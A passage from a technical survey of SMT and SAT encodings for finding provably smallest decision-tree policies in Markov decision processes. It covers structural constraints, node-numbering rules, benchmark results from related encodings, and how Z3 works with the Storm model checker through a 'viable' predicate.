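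Mapping can also leave the action unspecified in some states. Andriushchenko and colleagues do this in their own encoding, which fixes the shape of the tree in advance and so has no child indices. They require the tree to match the policy only in states that the policy can reach, excluding goal states, where the action no longer matters. This can make the tree smaller. For example, the policy "take action 1 if x differs from y" needs 7 nodes. If the state (1, 1) is unreachable, the tree may take action 1 there too, and the policy becomes "take action 1 if x or y is 1", which needs only 5.

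### The complete solution for three nodes

For the policy "act 1 if x = 1" and N = 3, the formula has 19 assertions: one for the leaf count, two for parents, 12 for the functions and four for the policy. The example is small enough to solve by hand.

Node 0 must be an inner node. If it were a leaf, f₀ would give const₀ in every state, but the policy requires 0 in (0, 0) and 1 in (1, 0). By the leaf count, nodes 1 and 2 are therefore leaves. Each needs a parent, and only node 0 can be one, so the children of node 0 are nodes 1 and 2 in some order.

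If node 0 tests y, the states (0, 0) and (1, 0) go to the same leaf and receive the same action, which is wrong. So it tests x. With a threshold of 0 or less the test holds in all four states, and with a threshold of 2 or more it holds in none, so the threshold has to be 1. If the left child is node 1, the full assignment is

| Node | is_leaf | prop_index | const | left | right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
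| 0 | false | 0 (feature x) | 1 (threshold) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | true | any | 0 (action) | any | any |
| 2 | true | any | 1 (action) | any | any |

The only other solution exchanges the numbers of the two leaves. Both describe the same tree.

The solver also has to give values to the three functions. These are the 12 function equations, three nodes times four states, with this assignment filled in:

| State | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 0 |
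|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | f₁(0, 0) = const₁ = 0 | f₂(0, 0) = const₂ = 1 | f₀(0, 0) = f₁(0, 0) = 0 |
| (0, 1) | f₁(0, 1) = const₁ = 0 | f₂(0, 1) = const₂ = 1 | f₀(0, 1) = f₁(0, 1) = 0 |
| (1, 0) | f₁(1, 0) = const₁ = 0 | f₂(1, 0) = const₂ = 1 | f₀(1, 0) = f₂(1, 0) = 1 |
| (1, 1) | f₁(1, 1) = const₁ = 0 | f₂(1, 1) = const₂ = 1 | f₀(1, 1) = f₂(1, 1) = 1 |

The column for node 0 matches the policy, so the formula is satisfiable. Each function is defined on all states, so f₂(0, 0) has a value even though the state (0, 0) never reaches node 2. This makes it possible to write the formula before the paths are known.

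### Structures that are not trees

The two structure constraints are supposed to guarantee a tree, but they do not quite do so. Take N = 5 and this assignment:

| Node | Type | left | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | leaf | any | any |
| 1 | inner | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | inner | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | leaf | any | any |
| 4 | leaf | any | any |

There are three leaves, as required. Nodes 1 and 4 have node 2 as their only parent, and nodes 2 and 3 have node 1 as theirs. Both constraints hold, but nodes 1 and 2 are each other's children, and neither is connected to the root.

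This can happen even with three nodes. If the root is a leaf, node 1 can be its own left child and have node 2 as its right child.

Such a loop makes the function equations circular but does not affect the policy. When the tests of nodes 1 and 2 both fail in a state s, the equations require f₁(s) = f₂(s) and f₂(s) = f₁(s), so the solver can choose any action for the two nodes to share in that state. The policy is f₀, which does not depend on f₁ or f₂. In the example the root is a leaf, so the policy takes the same action in every state and needs only one node.

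The same holds for every N. Suppose a path down from the root ran into a loop. If the root were on the loop, it would have a parent, which the constraints exclude. Otherwise the path would enter the loop from outside, and the node where it entered would have two parents, one on the path and one on the loop, which the constraints also exclude. So the nodes reachable from the root always form a tree with at most N nodes, and every state follows a finite path to a leaf whose action equals f₀. Anyone who prints the result should start at the root and leave out the nodes it does not reach.

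Conversely, every policy that fits a tree with at most N nodes satisfies the formula. If its tree is too small, one can replace a leaf with an inner node that has any test and two leaves with the old action. This adds two nodes without changing the policy. The formula is therefore satisfiable for exactly those policies that fit in at most N nodes, with or without detached loops.

This argument needs the leaf count. Suppose we drop it and keep only the parent constraint. With N = 3, let node 0 be an inner node with children 1 and 2, let node 1 be an inner node whose two children are both node 0, and let node 2 be a leaf. Nodes 1 and 2 each have exactly one parent. If node 0 tests x ≥ 2, which always fails, then the equations reduce to f₀(s) = f₁(s) and f₁(s) = f₀(s) in every state. The root is now on the loop, so the solver can choose any action in each state, and "act 1 if x differs from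 y" would appear to fit in three nodes. The leaf count rules this out because it requires two leaves and there is only one.

Detached loops do not affect the answer, but they do add to the search. With N = 5 there are 10 ways to choose the two inner nodes and 24 ways to distribute nodes 1 to 4 over the four places for children, so 240 structures satisfy both constraints. Only 48 of these are trees that contain all five nodes, since such a tree has two possible shapes and 24 numberings. In general, with m = (N − 1)/2 inner nodes, the counts are

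structures: (N choose m) · (N − 1)!

trees with all N nodes: (2m choose m)/(m + 1) · (N − 1)!

and their ratio is exactly N to 1. At 15 nodes, 14 of every 15 permitted structures have a detached part. How much time this costs is hard to predict, because a solver can discard many structures at once, and the extra ones also provide extra ways to satisfy the formula.

A single additional rule removes all of them: the number of a child must be larger than the number of its parent. For node 1 this is

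```
(assert (=> (not leaf1) (and (> left1 1) (> right1 1))))
```

Numbers then increase along every downward path, so no path can return to where it started. In the five-node example, node 2 breaks the rule because its left child is node 1. The rule never excludes a tree altogether, since one can always number the nodes level by level from the top. It does exclude many of the numberings, and of the 240 structures for N = 5 only 16 remain. (If node 1 is the second inner node there are 12, and if node 2 is, its children must be 3 and 4, which gives the other 4.)

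Heck and colleagues introduce their two constraints with the word "includes", so their implementation may have others, such as this one. That would not affect the validity of their results.

### Policies that need five or seven nodes

"Act 1 if both are 1" does not fit in three nodes. A tree with one test sends (1, 0) and (1, 1) to the same leaf if it tests x, and (0, 1) and (1, 1) to the same leaf if it tests y. Both pairs need different actions. With N = 5 the formula is satisfiable, for example by

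| Node | is_leaf | prop_index | const | left | right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | 0 (feature x) | 1 (threshold) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | true | any | 0 (action) | any | any |
| 2 | false | 1 (feature y) | 1 (threshold) | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | true | any | 0 (action) | any | any |
| 4 | true | any | 1 (action) | any | any |

The function equations now form longer chains. In the state (1, 0), the root's test holds and node 2's test fails, so f₀(1, 0) = f₂(1, 0) = f₃(1, 0) = const₃ = 0.

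For "act 1 if x differs from y", N = 5 is unsatisfiable because the four states need four leaves and a tree with five nodes has only three. Two states that need different actions cannot share a leaf. The states (0, 1) and (1, 0) both need action 1, but they cannot share a leaf either. If they did, every test on the path to that leaf would give the same result for both values of the variable it tests. All four states would then reach the leaf, including (0, 0), which needs action 0. The same argument shows that (0, 0) and (1, 1) cannot share a leaf.

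A tree with N = 7 nodes has four leaves. The root tests x ≥ 1, both of its children test y ≥ 1, and the leaves are labelled, from left to right, with actions 0, 1, 1 and 0.

Z3 does not start with this argument about shared leaves. It has to get there by trying partial assignments and learning from conflicts. For instance, it might guess that node 0 tests x ≥ 1 and that its left child is node 1, a leaf. Then

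f₀(0, 0) = f₁(0, 0) = const₁ = f₁(0, 1) = f₀(0, 1)

but the policy requires 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The solver can then learn a clause that forbids this combination of guesses. The clause does not mention nodes 2, 3 and 4 at all, so it rules out every way of filling them in. But it does mention node 1, and the solver may have to learn almost the same clause again for a left child numbered 2, 3 or 4. A good deal of the work on such encodings goes into avoiding this kind of repetition.

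There are 16 policies on these four states, and the node counts they need are easy to list:

| Smallest N | Number of policies | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | the same action everywhere |
| 3 | 4 | depends on x alone or on y alone |
| 5 | 8 | one state has a different action from the other three |
| 7 | 2 | depends on whether x and y are equal |

In synthesis, a limit of three nodes therefore allows 6 of the 16 policies, and a limit of five nodes allows 14. If only the two policies in the last row have sufficient value, the solver will report "unsatisfiable" for N = 1, 3 and 5.

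### Finding the smallest tree

If the formula is satisfiable for some N, a smaller tree may also work. When asked for a seven-node tree for "act 1 if x = 1", the solver may return one with redundant tests or a detached loop, because the formula does not favour small trees.

To find the smallest tree, one starts at N = 1 and raises N by two, since N is always odd, until the formula becomes satisfiable. The first N that works is the minimum. The unsatisfiable result for N − 2 alone proves this, because any smaller tree that worked could be padded to satisfy the formula for N − 2.

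Heck and colleagues use this to find trees that are provably the smallest for a given value threshold. In one of their models, Rocks-6-4, an agent must collect four rocks on a 6×6 grid. A single policy must work for every placement of the rocks in the model, without seeing where they are. No tree with one or three nodes achieves this, but one with five does. Its two inner nodes test x ≥ 6 and y ≥ 2, and its leaves name the actions up, left and down. The agent slips to the left of its direction of movement with probability 0.1, so these three actions are enough to take it in a spiral through every cell.

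They ran every odd N from 1 to 15 on each model instead of stopping at the first success. Some of the outcomes are:

| Model | Proved that no tree exists | Found a tree | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| rocks-6-4 | 1, 3 | 5, 7, 9, 13 | 11, 15 |
| refuel-06 | 1 to 9 | 11, 13, 15 | |
| mem_2_obstacles-2-3 | 1 to 13 | 15 | |
| mem_3_obstacles-3-3 | 1 to 15 | | |
| catch-5 | 1 to 7 | | 9 to 15 |

The smallest trees for the first three models therefore have 5, 11 and 15 nodes. For mem_3_obstacles-3-3, any tree that meets the threshold must have at least 17 nodes, if one exists. For catch-5, the lower bound is 9 nodes.

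The gaps for rocks-6-4 come only from the limits of the search. A five-node tree exists, and with padding it satisfies the formulas for 11 and 15 nodes, so the correct answer in both cases is "satisfiable". For catch-5, proving that seven nodes are too few does not show whether nine are enough, so the solver has to start on a larger formula.

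## Design choices inherited from SAT encodings of decision trees

The encoding that inspired SMPMC, developed by Narodytska and colleagues in 2018, is used to find the smallest decision tree that correctly classifies a set of examples. Each example has a yes-or-no value for every feature and one of two labels. Mapping a policy is the same kind of problem, with states as examples and actions as labels. Later work has changed nearly every part of this encoding, and the measurements show which parts take a solver the most time.

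### The 2018 encoding

Where SMPMC has a single integer for the left child of a node, the SAT encoding needs a separate true-or-false variable for each possible child. The nodes have numbers from 1 to N, and the main variables are:

- vᵢ is true if node i is a leaf.
- lᵢⱼ and rᵢⱼ are true if node j is the left or right child of node i.
- pⱼᵢ is true if node i is the parent of node j.
- aᵣⱼ is true if node j tests feature r.
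- cⱼ is the label of node j if it is a leaf.

A test sends examples with value 0 to the left and examples with value 1 to the right. Two more variables for each feature and node record which of the feature's values cannot reach the node. If the path to node j turns right at a test of x, no example with x = 0 reaches j. A leaf with label 0 is correct if its path excludes every example with label 1, so the formula requires the path to exclude at least one feature value of each such example.

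In a tree for the policy "choose action 1 if x and y are both 1", the leaf for x = 1 and y = 0 has label 0. This leaf is correct because the only example with label 1 is (1, 1), and the path to the leaf excludes y = 1. With K features, M examples and N nodes, the size of the formula grows in proportion to K·N² + M·N·K.

Narodytska and colleagues gave the solver 1,000 seconds per problem. For a data set called Mouse, with 70 examples, it took 13 seconds to find a tree with 15 nodes and prove it minimal. A SAT encoding from 2009 had needed 577 seconds on an older machine, even though it fixed the shape of the tree in advance. The number of nodes alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. The largest tree they proved minimal had 35 nodes and took 199 seconds, for 683 examples from a cancer data set whose features they had first cut from 89 to 9. But with all 21 binary features of the Car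 data set, they solved only 3 of 20 random samples of 172 examples each, with trees of about 24 nodes.

### How the nodes are numbered

Narodytska and colleagues number the nodes level by level, from left to right. Siblings then have consecutive numbers, the left sibling's number is even, and no child of node i has a number above 2i + 1. For N = 5 nodes, only two structures satisfy these constraints, one for each possible shape. The two structure constraints that Heck and colleagues name for SMPMC allow 24 numberings of each shape, or 48 numbered trees in total. They also allow structures with detached loops.

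For trees with nine or more nodes, the basic constraints allow a few structures in which two inner nodes on the same level have their children in the wrong order. At nine nodes, they allow 16 structures for 14 tree shapes. Additional constraints remove the surplus by counting inner nodes. If node i is the t-th inner node, its left child must be node 2t. Narodytska and colleagues report that these additions made the solver 10% to 50% faster.

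With a free numbering, only the root's number is fixed, so the same 15-node tree can be numbered in 14! = 87,178,291,200 ways. Requiring every child to have a larger number than its parent reduces this to about 22 million for the complete tree of depth 3 and to 645,120 for a chain of depth 7. Numbering the nodes level by level leaves one numbering for each tree.

As with the detached loops, solving time does not grow by the same factor. The duplicates slow the solver most when no tree exists, because it then has to exclude all of them. Heck and colleagues mention no ordering rule. If their implementation has none, numbering the nodes level by level would be an easy improvement, and should help most with their proofs that no tree of a given size exists.

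### Thresholds on non-binary features

With yes-or-no features, a node cannot test x ≤ 4 directly, so encodings usually replace each numeric feature with one binary feature per possible threshold. This produces only ten binary features for the two coordinates of a 6×6 grid, but it can produce thousands for measured data. The Banknote data set has 1,372 examples and four numeric features, which become 5,016 binary ones.

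*SAT-Based Approach for Learning Optimal Decision Trees with Non-Binary Features* (Shati, Cohen and McIlraith, 2021) leaves the threshold out of the formula. Each inner node has a variable for every feature it might test and a variable for every example. An example's variable is true if the example would go left at that node. With the examples sorted by the tested feature, the formula requires that if one goes left, the one before it does too, and that examples with equal values go the same way. If a node on the 3×3 grid tests x and column 1 goes left, for instance, column 0 must also go left. The examples on the left therefore have the lowest values, and the highest of these can serve as the threshold once the solver has finished.

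On the Banknote data set, this encoding found a tree of minimum depth, 4, in 5.8 seconds. Florent Avellaneda's 2020 encoding, which uses binary features, did not finish within 30 minutes. On Wine, which has 178 examples and 13 features, this encoding took 0.11 seconds and Avellaneda's took 14.75. Avellaneda's was faster on Car, whose six features have few values and become only 15 binary ones. It took 89 seconds, while this encoding ran out of time.

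Some features, such as the type of a transaction, have no natural order. Shati and colleagues let a node send any subset of the categories to the left. On 186 examples from a protein data set, they found a tree of depth 4 in 0.7 seconds this way. When each test could single out only one category, the solver proved that depth 6 was not enough and timed out on depth 7. But a subset test with many categories is harder to read than a threshold, so the smaller depth overstates how much easier the tree is for a person to read.

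SMPMC avoids the extra features by making the threshold an integer unknown, constᵢ. Different thresholds can still split the states in the same way. For example, if x is always 0 or 1, then x ≥ 2 and x ≥ 3 are both false in every state, and the solver may have to reject each of them.

### Bounding size or depth

A bound on the node count does not fix the shape of the tree. There are 14 shapes with nine nodes, 429 with 15 and 9,694,845 with 31. Janota and Morgado (2020), in *SAT-based Encodings for Optimal Decision Trees with Explicit Paths*, noticed that solvers could struggle even with nine nodes, although there are few enough shapes to try one by one.

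Their encoding describes a tree by its root-to-leaf paths instead of its nodes. A tree with N nodes has (N + 1)/2 paths, which the encoding lists from left to right. For each step of each path, the variables record whether the path goes left or right, whether it has already ended, and whether it is still at the same node as the path before it. The number of steps limits the depth, so one formula can bound both size and depth.

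The paths must leave no gaps. Where two neighbouring paths separate, the earlier one goes left and the later one goes right. After that, the earlier path may only go right or end, and the later path may only go left or end. The list "left-left, left-right, right" passes this test and describes a tree with three leaves. The list "left-left, right" fails because the earlier path goes left again after the two separate, which leaves out the path "left-right".

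Janota and Morgado also split the search by shape. They fix the upper part of the tree, let the solver complete it, and repeat this for every possible upper part. They compared the methods on random samples of 20% and 50% of various data sets, with 136 and 357 examples on average. The table gives the number of problems solved within 1,000 seconds each:

| Method | 20% samples (754 problems) | 50% samples (709 problems) |
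|---|---|---|
| Original tool from 2018 | 394 | 249 |
| 2018 encoding, newer solver | 457 | 337 |
| 2018 encoding, newer solver, split by shape | 473 | 345 |
| Paths | 458 | 339 |
| Paths, split by shape | 470 | 342 |
| Paths, smallest depth first, then size | 519 | 352 |

Switching to paths made almost no difference by itself. A newer solver and a better encoding of the counting constraints helped far more, as did minimising depth first. But minimising depth first finds the smallest tree among those of minimum depth, and a deeper tree may have fewer nodes. The solved problems were mostly small, with trees of five to eight nodes on average. Only a handful of trees had 29 nodes. One of these, for a sample of data on surgical patients, had depth 6, while a standard heuristic produced a tree with 37 nodes and depth 11. All the methods that minimise size alone timed out on that sample.

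A larger comparison gave a similar result. Schidler and Szeider (2024), in *SAT-based Decision Tree Learning for Large Data Sets*, ran several encodings on 69 data sets for up to six hours. The encoding by Shati and colleagues, which assumes a complete tree of a given depth, fully solved 36 of them, while the 2018 encoding, which bounds only the node count, solved 12. When the solver also had to minimise the size at the optimal depth, the encoding by Shati and colleagues solved 27.

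Complete trees are wasteful when the data require one long branch, since a complete tree of depth 10 has 2,047 nodes. On artificial data sets of this kind built by Schidler and Szeider, the 2018 encoding reached depth 14 in 21 minutes with only 29 nodes, while the encoding for complete trees got no further than depth 12 within an hour. SMPMC bounds the node count, so it can find such thin trees, but its solver has to search through all the tree shapes.

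### Tests on weighted sums

An oblique tree tests weighted sums of features, such as 2x − 3y ≥ 1, so it avoids the staircases that Vasic and colleagues illustrated with their diagonal grid. In *Learning Optimal Oblique Decision Trees with (Max)SAT*, Avellaneda (2025) limits each test to two features, which keeps it fairly readable. He compares two ways of finding the best tree of a given depth. Both use MaxSAT or its SMT counterpart, in which the solver may violate some constraints but minimises how many. Here each violation is a misclassified example.

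One version gives Z3 the weights and the threshold as unknown real numbers. The other has no weights. It treats the examples as points in a plane, with the two tested features as coordinates, and uses a geometric condition for when a straight line can separate two groups. If two points lie on the upper-right side of a line, so does every point on the segment between them and every point reached from that segment by moving diagonally up and to the right. The same holds on the other side for moves down and to the left. Avellaneda proves that a separating line exists whenever no point breaks these rules, so clauses about triples of examples are enough. Once the solver has assigned examples to the left and right branches, a standard algorithm computes the line.

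These are some results for depth 2, with a limit of three hours. The percentages are the best possible accuracy on the training examples:

| Data set | Examples | One feature per test | Two features, MaxSAT | Two features, Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body index | 500 | 61.0%, 540 s | 90.6%, 98 s | 5,800 s |
| Cryotherapy | 90 | 94.4%, 0.2 s | 97.8%, 2.1 s | 1,800 s |
| Balance-scale | 625 | 71.7%, 56 s | 82.9%, 2,800 s | timed out |
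| Breast cancer | 116 | 82.8%, 12 s | timed out | timed out |

Weighted sums can make a shallow tree much more accurate, but they usually make it harder to find. The body index data are an exception, presumably because the index depends on height and weight together. Z3 was 59 times slower than the MaxSAT solver on the body index data and more than 800 times slower on Cryotherapy. SMPMC also uses Z3, but its tests compare one feature with an integer and involve no unknown real weights, so one cannot assume the same slowdowns for it.

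### Improving a large tree piece by piece

Trees for large data sets often have hundreds or thousands of nodes, which no exact method can handle as a whole. Schidler and Szeider use the SAT solver on small parts instead. Their method, DT-SLIM, starts with a tree from a fast heuristic, selects a subtree, and collects the examples that reach it. The solver then looks for a shallower tree that classifies these examples correctly. If it finds one, DT-SLIM replaces the subtree with it.

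If the selected piece ends above the leaves of the full tree, all examples that leave it at the same point get a new label unique to that point, so the solver has to keep them apart from the others. The method then reattaches the old subtree below that point wherever the new piece has a leaf with that label. All examples that reach this subtree also went through it before, so they still receive the correct labels.

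Schidler and Szeider tried this on the 32 data sets that none of the encodings could solve, allowing up to 12 hours per run. On one with 17,898 examples, the average tree shrank from 702 nodes to 563, and its depth fell from 23 to 11. On another with 60,000 examples, a tree shrank from 693 nodes to 309 while test accuracy stayed at 98%. The method can also make a tree larger, because it reduces depth first and a more balanced tree may need more nodes. On a data set with 30,000 examples, the depth had fallen from 68 to 58 by the time limit, but the node count had risen from about 7,800 to 9,360. None of these trees is provably minimal, because a tree can be larger than necessary even when every small part of it is optimal.

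### Minimum-size solvers since 2024

The strongest results for provably smallest trees no longer come from SAT. *Witty* (Staus, Komusiewicz and colleagues, 2024) presents a solver that starts with a single leaf and grows the tree by correcting its mistakes. The solver picks an example that the current tree misclassifies and tries every way of inserting one test and one new leaf that gives this example the right label. The example becomes the new leaf's witness and must stay in that leaf through all later changes. If the tree reaches the size limit and still misclassifies examples, the solver backtracks.

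Witty solved 388 of 700 problems from 35 data sets, taking at most an hour on each. MurTree, a solver based on dynamic programming, solved 371. Janota and Morgado's improved version of the 2018 encoding solved 331, and their path encoding solved 305. Witty was 32 times faster than MurTree on average, but the median speedup was 7 times, so a few extreme cases account for much of the average.

The largest tree that Witty found had 16 tests, which makes 33 nodes with the leaves. MurTree reached 20 tests, or 41 nodes, but only on data with binary features. For s tests and n examples, the worst-case running time of Witty's search is proportional to

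(δ · D · log s)ˢ · s · n

where δ is the largest number of features in which two examples differ and D is the largest number of values of a feature. The time grows only linearly with the number of examples but exponentially with the number of tests. This is why even a specialised solver gets stuck at a few dozen nodes.

*Interpretable and Constrained Machine Learning via Combinatorial Optimization* (Shati, 2025) also extended exact methods to oblique trees, constraints on how many examples each leaf must receive, and penalties that differ by type of error.

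### When the labels are open

In classification, if two examples with different labels reach the same leaf, the tree is wrong regardless of what the rest of it looks like. Witty relies on this when it picks a misclassified example, and it also uses such pairs to compute the minimum number of tests a tree needs. The same reasoning applies when mapping a policy, because the action in each state is given.

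In synthesis, the action in each state is not fixed in advance, so two states in the same leaf never contradict each other. Every tree represents some policy, and a tree fails only if that policy's value is too low. The solver therefore has more ways to succeed. With four actions, there are 65,536 ways to label the eight leaves of a 15-node tree, and any labelling with a high enough value will do. But proving that no tree works is harder, because the solver has to exclude all of these labellings without conflicting pairs to rule any out.

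Policies also lack the independence between subtrees that dynamic programming relies on. Once MurTree has chosen the test at the root, it can optimise the left and right subtrees separately, because the errors on one side do not depend on the other. In a policy, a run moves between the two sides, so the best actions on one side depend on the actions chosen on the other. On the 3×3 grid, going right in columns 0 and 1 is optimal if the policy goes up in column 2. If it goes right there as well, the robot never reaches the exit. Replacing a subtree with one that chooses different actions therefore requires evaluating the whole policy again.

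The number of correct labels is also a poor substitute for value. If we change only the action in (2, 1) of the same optimal grid policy from "up" to "right", the new policy still agrees with the optimal one in seven of the eight cells. A classifier with that accuracy might be good enough. But every run that would have reached the exit now gets stuck against the wall at (2, 1), so the probability of success drops from 1 to 0.

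## Joining the solver to a probabilistic model checker

The tree formula determines which policies fit a tree of a given size, but it does not encode their value. On the 3×3 grid, 52 policies fit a tree with three nodes. Only two of them are optimal, and the solver needs information about value to find one.

### Value equations inside the formula

The most direct way is to write the value into the same formula. For the grid, let v(x, y) be the expected number of steps from cell (x, y) to the exit. The cell (1, 0) then contributes one implication for each action:

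π(1, 0) = right ⇒ v(1, 0) = 1 + 0.9 · v(2, 0) + 0.1 · v(1, 0)

π(1, 0) = up ⇒ v(1, 0) = 1 + 0.9 · v(1, 1) + 0.1 · v(1, 0)

π(1, 0) = left ⇒ v(1, 0) = 1 + 0.9 · v(0, 0) + 0.1 · v(1, 0)

π(1, 0) = down ⇒ v(1, 0) = 1 + v(1, 0)

The other cells add similar implications. The formula also needs v(2, 2) = 0, nonnegative values for every v, and a threshold such as v(0, 0) ≤ 4.5. All the probabilities are constants, so every equation is linear, and an SMT solver can handle the whole formula with its procedure for linear real arithmetic. Heck and colleagues call such an encoding monolithic and built one as a baseline for SMPMC.

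A robot that goes down in (1, 0) stays stuck against the wall, so the equation for "down" has no solution. The formula therefore excludes any policy that assigns "down" to (1, 0), even one that never visits that cell. A complete encoding must track which cells the policy reaches. If v stood for the probability of reaching the exit, the equation would be v(1, 0) = v(1, 0), which is true for any number. The solver could then choose 1 and count the stuck robot as a success, so this version needs extra constraints too.

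The larger problem is speed. Suppose the threshold is 4 steps, which no policy can meet. A model checker shows this by computing the best value over all policies, which is 4.44. The SMT solver doesn't compute this value. As long as the action in a cell is undecided, none of the cell's four implications applies, and v may be any non-negative number there. If the solver has chosen right, right and up for the first three cells of a route, it has v(0, 0) = 3.33 + v(2, 1), and it can still meet the threshold by setting v(2, 1) to 0.5. It reaches a contradiction only when it chooses the fourth action, and it then has to rule out the other routes. Clause learning saves some of this work, but the solver still has to establish by search a bound that a model checker computes directly.

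Heck and colleagues add that linear-program solvers are typically much slower on MDPs than value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its successors. On the refuel-04 model, their baseline took 213 seconds to find a seven-node tree, while SMPMC took 1.6 seconds. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) also report in *An Oracle-Guided Approach to Constrained Policy Synthesis Under Uncertainty* that linear real arithmetic performed worse than their own methods, which use a model checker to compute the value.

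### Coloured MDPs and the predicate "viable"

SMPMC has Storm compute the value instead of encoding it in the formula. Z3 and Storm therefore need a common description of the choices that are still open. Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a beetle that has to cross a 3×3 grid from the south-west corner to the north-east corner. A fountain in the middle cell sprays it in a random direction. The tiles are red, green, blue or yellow. The beetle must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour, and it must choose different directions for blue and yellow.

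A policy for the beetle consists of four controllable parameters, d_r, d_g, d_b and d_y, one for each colour. Each is 0 for north, 1 for west, 2 for south or 3 for east. In a harder version, the beetle may start in any of three corners, and two uncontrollable parameters, s_x and s_y, give its starting position. Uncontrollable parameters describe the environment rather than the policy.

A coloured MDP connects such parameters to an ordinary MDP. For each state s and action a, it has a set κ(s, a) of the parameter assignments that make the agent take a in s. Every complete assignment must select exactly one action in each state. On a blue tile, for example, κ(s, east) contains all assignments with d_b = 3. Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced the concept to describe several synthesis problems in the same way, including partly written programs and agents with limited sight. *Fast Computation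 of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (2026) uses a simpler definition, in which each state has one colour and a policy must take the same action in all states of the same colour. The beetle's floor fits this definition too. If an agent sees only part of the state, each observation is a colour.

One coloured MDP can represent several environments if each of its actions pairs an environment with an ordinary action. A pair is available if the uncontrollable parameters select that environment and the controllable ones select that action. The controllable parameters are the same for all environments, so the policy cannot depend on which environment it is in.

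The formula that Z3 receives contains a predicate called viable, which takes all the parameters as arguments. For a complete assignment θ,

viable(θ) is true exactly when V(C[θ]) ≥ ν

where C[θ] is the Markov chain that remains when θ has fixed every choice, V is its value and ν is the value threshold. For the beetle, the target tile gives a reward of 1 and the threshold is 1, so the beetle has to reach the target with probability 1.

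Defining viable by listing whether it is true for each assignment is practical only for small models. With a fixed start, the beetle has 4⁴ = 256 assignments, of which 192 have different directions for blue and yellow, but many of Heck and colleagues' models have more than 10¹⁰⁰ before constraints. Heck and colleagues instead use user propagators, a Z3 feature described in *Satisfiability Modulo Custom Theories in Z3* (Bjørner, Eisenhofer and Kovács, 2023). The user supplies functions that Z3 calls during its search, so nobody has to write out the facts of the theory beforehand. *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*, by Bjørner and Nachmanson, describes how this fits Z3's general design, in which separate theory solvers cooperate around a SAT solver. The theory solver for viable is a probabilistic model checker.

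### Checking partial assignments

The theory solver does not wait for a complete policy. The search goes as follows:

1. Z3 gives a parameter a value and passes it to the theory solver.
2. The theory solver removes every action from the MDP that is incompatible with the values assigned so far.
3. Storm computes the best value of the MDP that remains.
4. If this value is below the threshold, the theory solver reports a conflict, and Z3 learns a clause that forbids it. Otherwise Z3 continues with the next parameter.

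Let η be the set of all complete assignments that agree with the values so far, and let C[η] be the MDP left after step 2. An action stays in C[η] if at least one assignment in η uses it. The check relies on the inequality

max over θ in η of V(C[θ]) ≤ V_max(C[η])

where V_max is the best value over all policies of the MDP. Each θ in η corresponds to one policy of C[η], so the maximum on the right includes it. If the right-hand side is below ν, no way of completing the assignment can reach the threshold, and Z3 can safely discard all of them.

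The inequality can be strict because some policies of C[η] correspond to no assignment. While d_b is open, a policy of C[η] may go east on one blue tile and north on another, which the real beetle may not do. Češka, Jansen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains* (2019) to analyse millions of related Markov chains at once. An existing method combined the chains into one large MDP, in which the first action selects a chain and the run stays in it. The size of this MDP is proportional to the number of chains. Češka and colleagues made it far smaller by not recording which chain the run is in. The run can then switch between chains, which can only raise the maximum and lower the minimum, so the resulting bounds are safe but may be loose.

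The number of iterations depends heavily on how loose they are. For a power-management model with 1.65 million states and 43 million assignments, SMPMC proved in one iteration, which took 53 seconds, that no assignment meets the threshold. The 4x3-95 model has only 54 states when the agent has three memory states, but SMPMC needed 575,661 iterations and 709 seconds to prove the same thing. The monolithic formula is sometimes faster. For one version of the nrp-8 model, this baseline finished its proof in 108 seconds, while SMPMC took 406 seconds and about 366,000 iterations.

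For a partial assignment, a result at or above the threshold is inconclusive, because the policy that attains it may not correspond to any assignment. Deciding exactly whether a partial assignment can still succeed is NP-hard, so the theory solver does not attempt it. When all parameters have values, each state has a single action left and C[η] is a Markov chain. The check then gives the value of the one remaining policy, up to numerical precision. There are finitely many assignments, so with exact values and enough time the search would always reach an answer.

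Heck and colleagues made two changes to save time. The theory solver reports no conflicts until Z3 has reached its first complete assignment, because that assignment is sometimes already a solution. SMPMC spends most of its time in model checking, so the theory solver also stores earlier results to keep Storm from repeating computations.

### One conflict in the beetle example

Suppose Z3 has assigned the beetle north on yellow, south on red and west on blue, but has not yet assigned a direction on green. In the example from Heck and colleagues, the beetle starts on a yellow tile and goes north to a blue one. On the blue tile it tries to go west, but it is at the western edge of the grid, so it stays there. The best value of the remaining MDP is therefore 0 whichever direction the beetle takes on green. This is below the threshold of 1, so the partial assignment is a conflict.

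This conflict excludes only four policies, one for each direction on green. But the beetle never reaches a red tile, so the direction on red does not affect the failure. To remove such parameters, the theory solver finds the states reachable in C[η] and keeps an assigned parameter only if the choice of action in at least one of these states depends on it. Changing any other parameter leaves the reachable part of the MDP unchanged, so the best value stays the same and the smaller assignment is still a conflict.

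In the example, only the starting tile and the blue tile north of it are reachable. The theory solver drops d_r and reports

d_y = north and d_b = west

Z3 adds a clause that forbids this combination, which excludes 16 of the 192 policies. The reduction takes very little computation because it finds the reachable states with a graph search. It does not always give the smallest possible conflict, because a parameter can affect a reachable state without contributing to the low value.

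### Policies that must work in every environment

A robust policy has to meet the threshold in all environments. With x for the controllable parameters and y for the uncontrollable ones, Heck and colleagues write this as

there is an x such that for all y: τ(x, y) → viable(x, y)

The formula τ contains the constraints on the parameters, such as the rule about blue and yellow or the list of possible starting corners. Because of the arrow, the requirement applies only to environments that satisfy these constraints.

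If x violates the constraints in every environment, τ(x, y) is always false and the implication is always true, so a policy that breaks the rules would count as a solution. Heck and colleagues assume that x satisfies the constraints in at least one environment, and their appendix gives a longer formula that states this explicitly. This condition is essential when τ requires the policy to fit a small tree, because otherwise any policy that does not fit would pass.

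Z3 handles "for all" with model-based quantifier instantiation. It generates a candidate policy and searches for an environment that defeats it. If it finds one, it adds a constraint based on that environment and tries again. It stops when no environment defeats the current policy or no policies are left.

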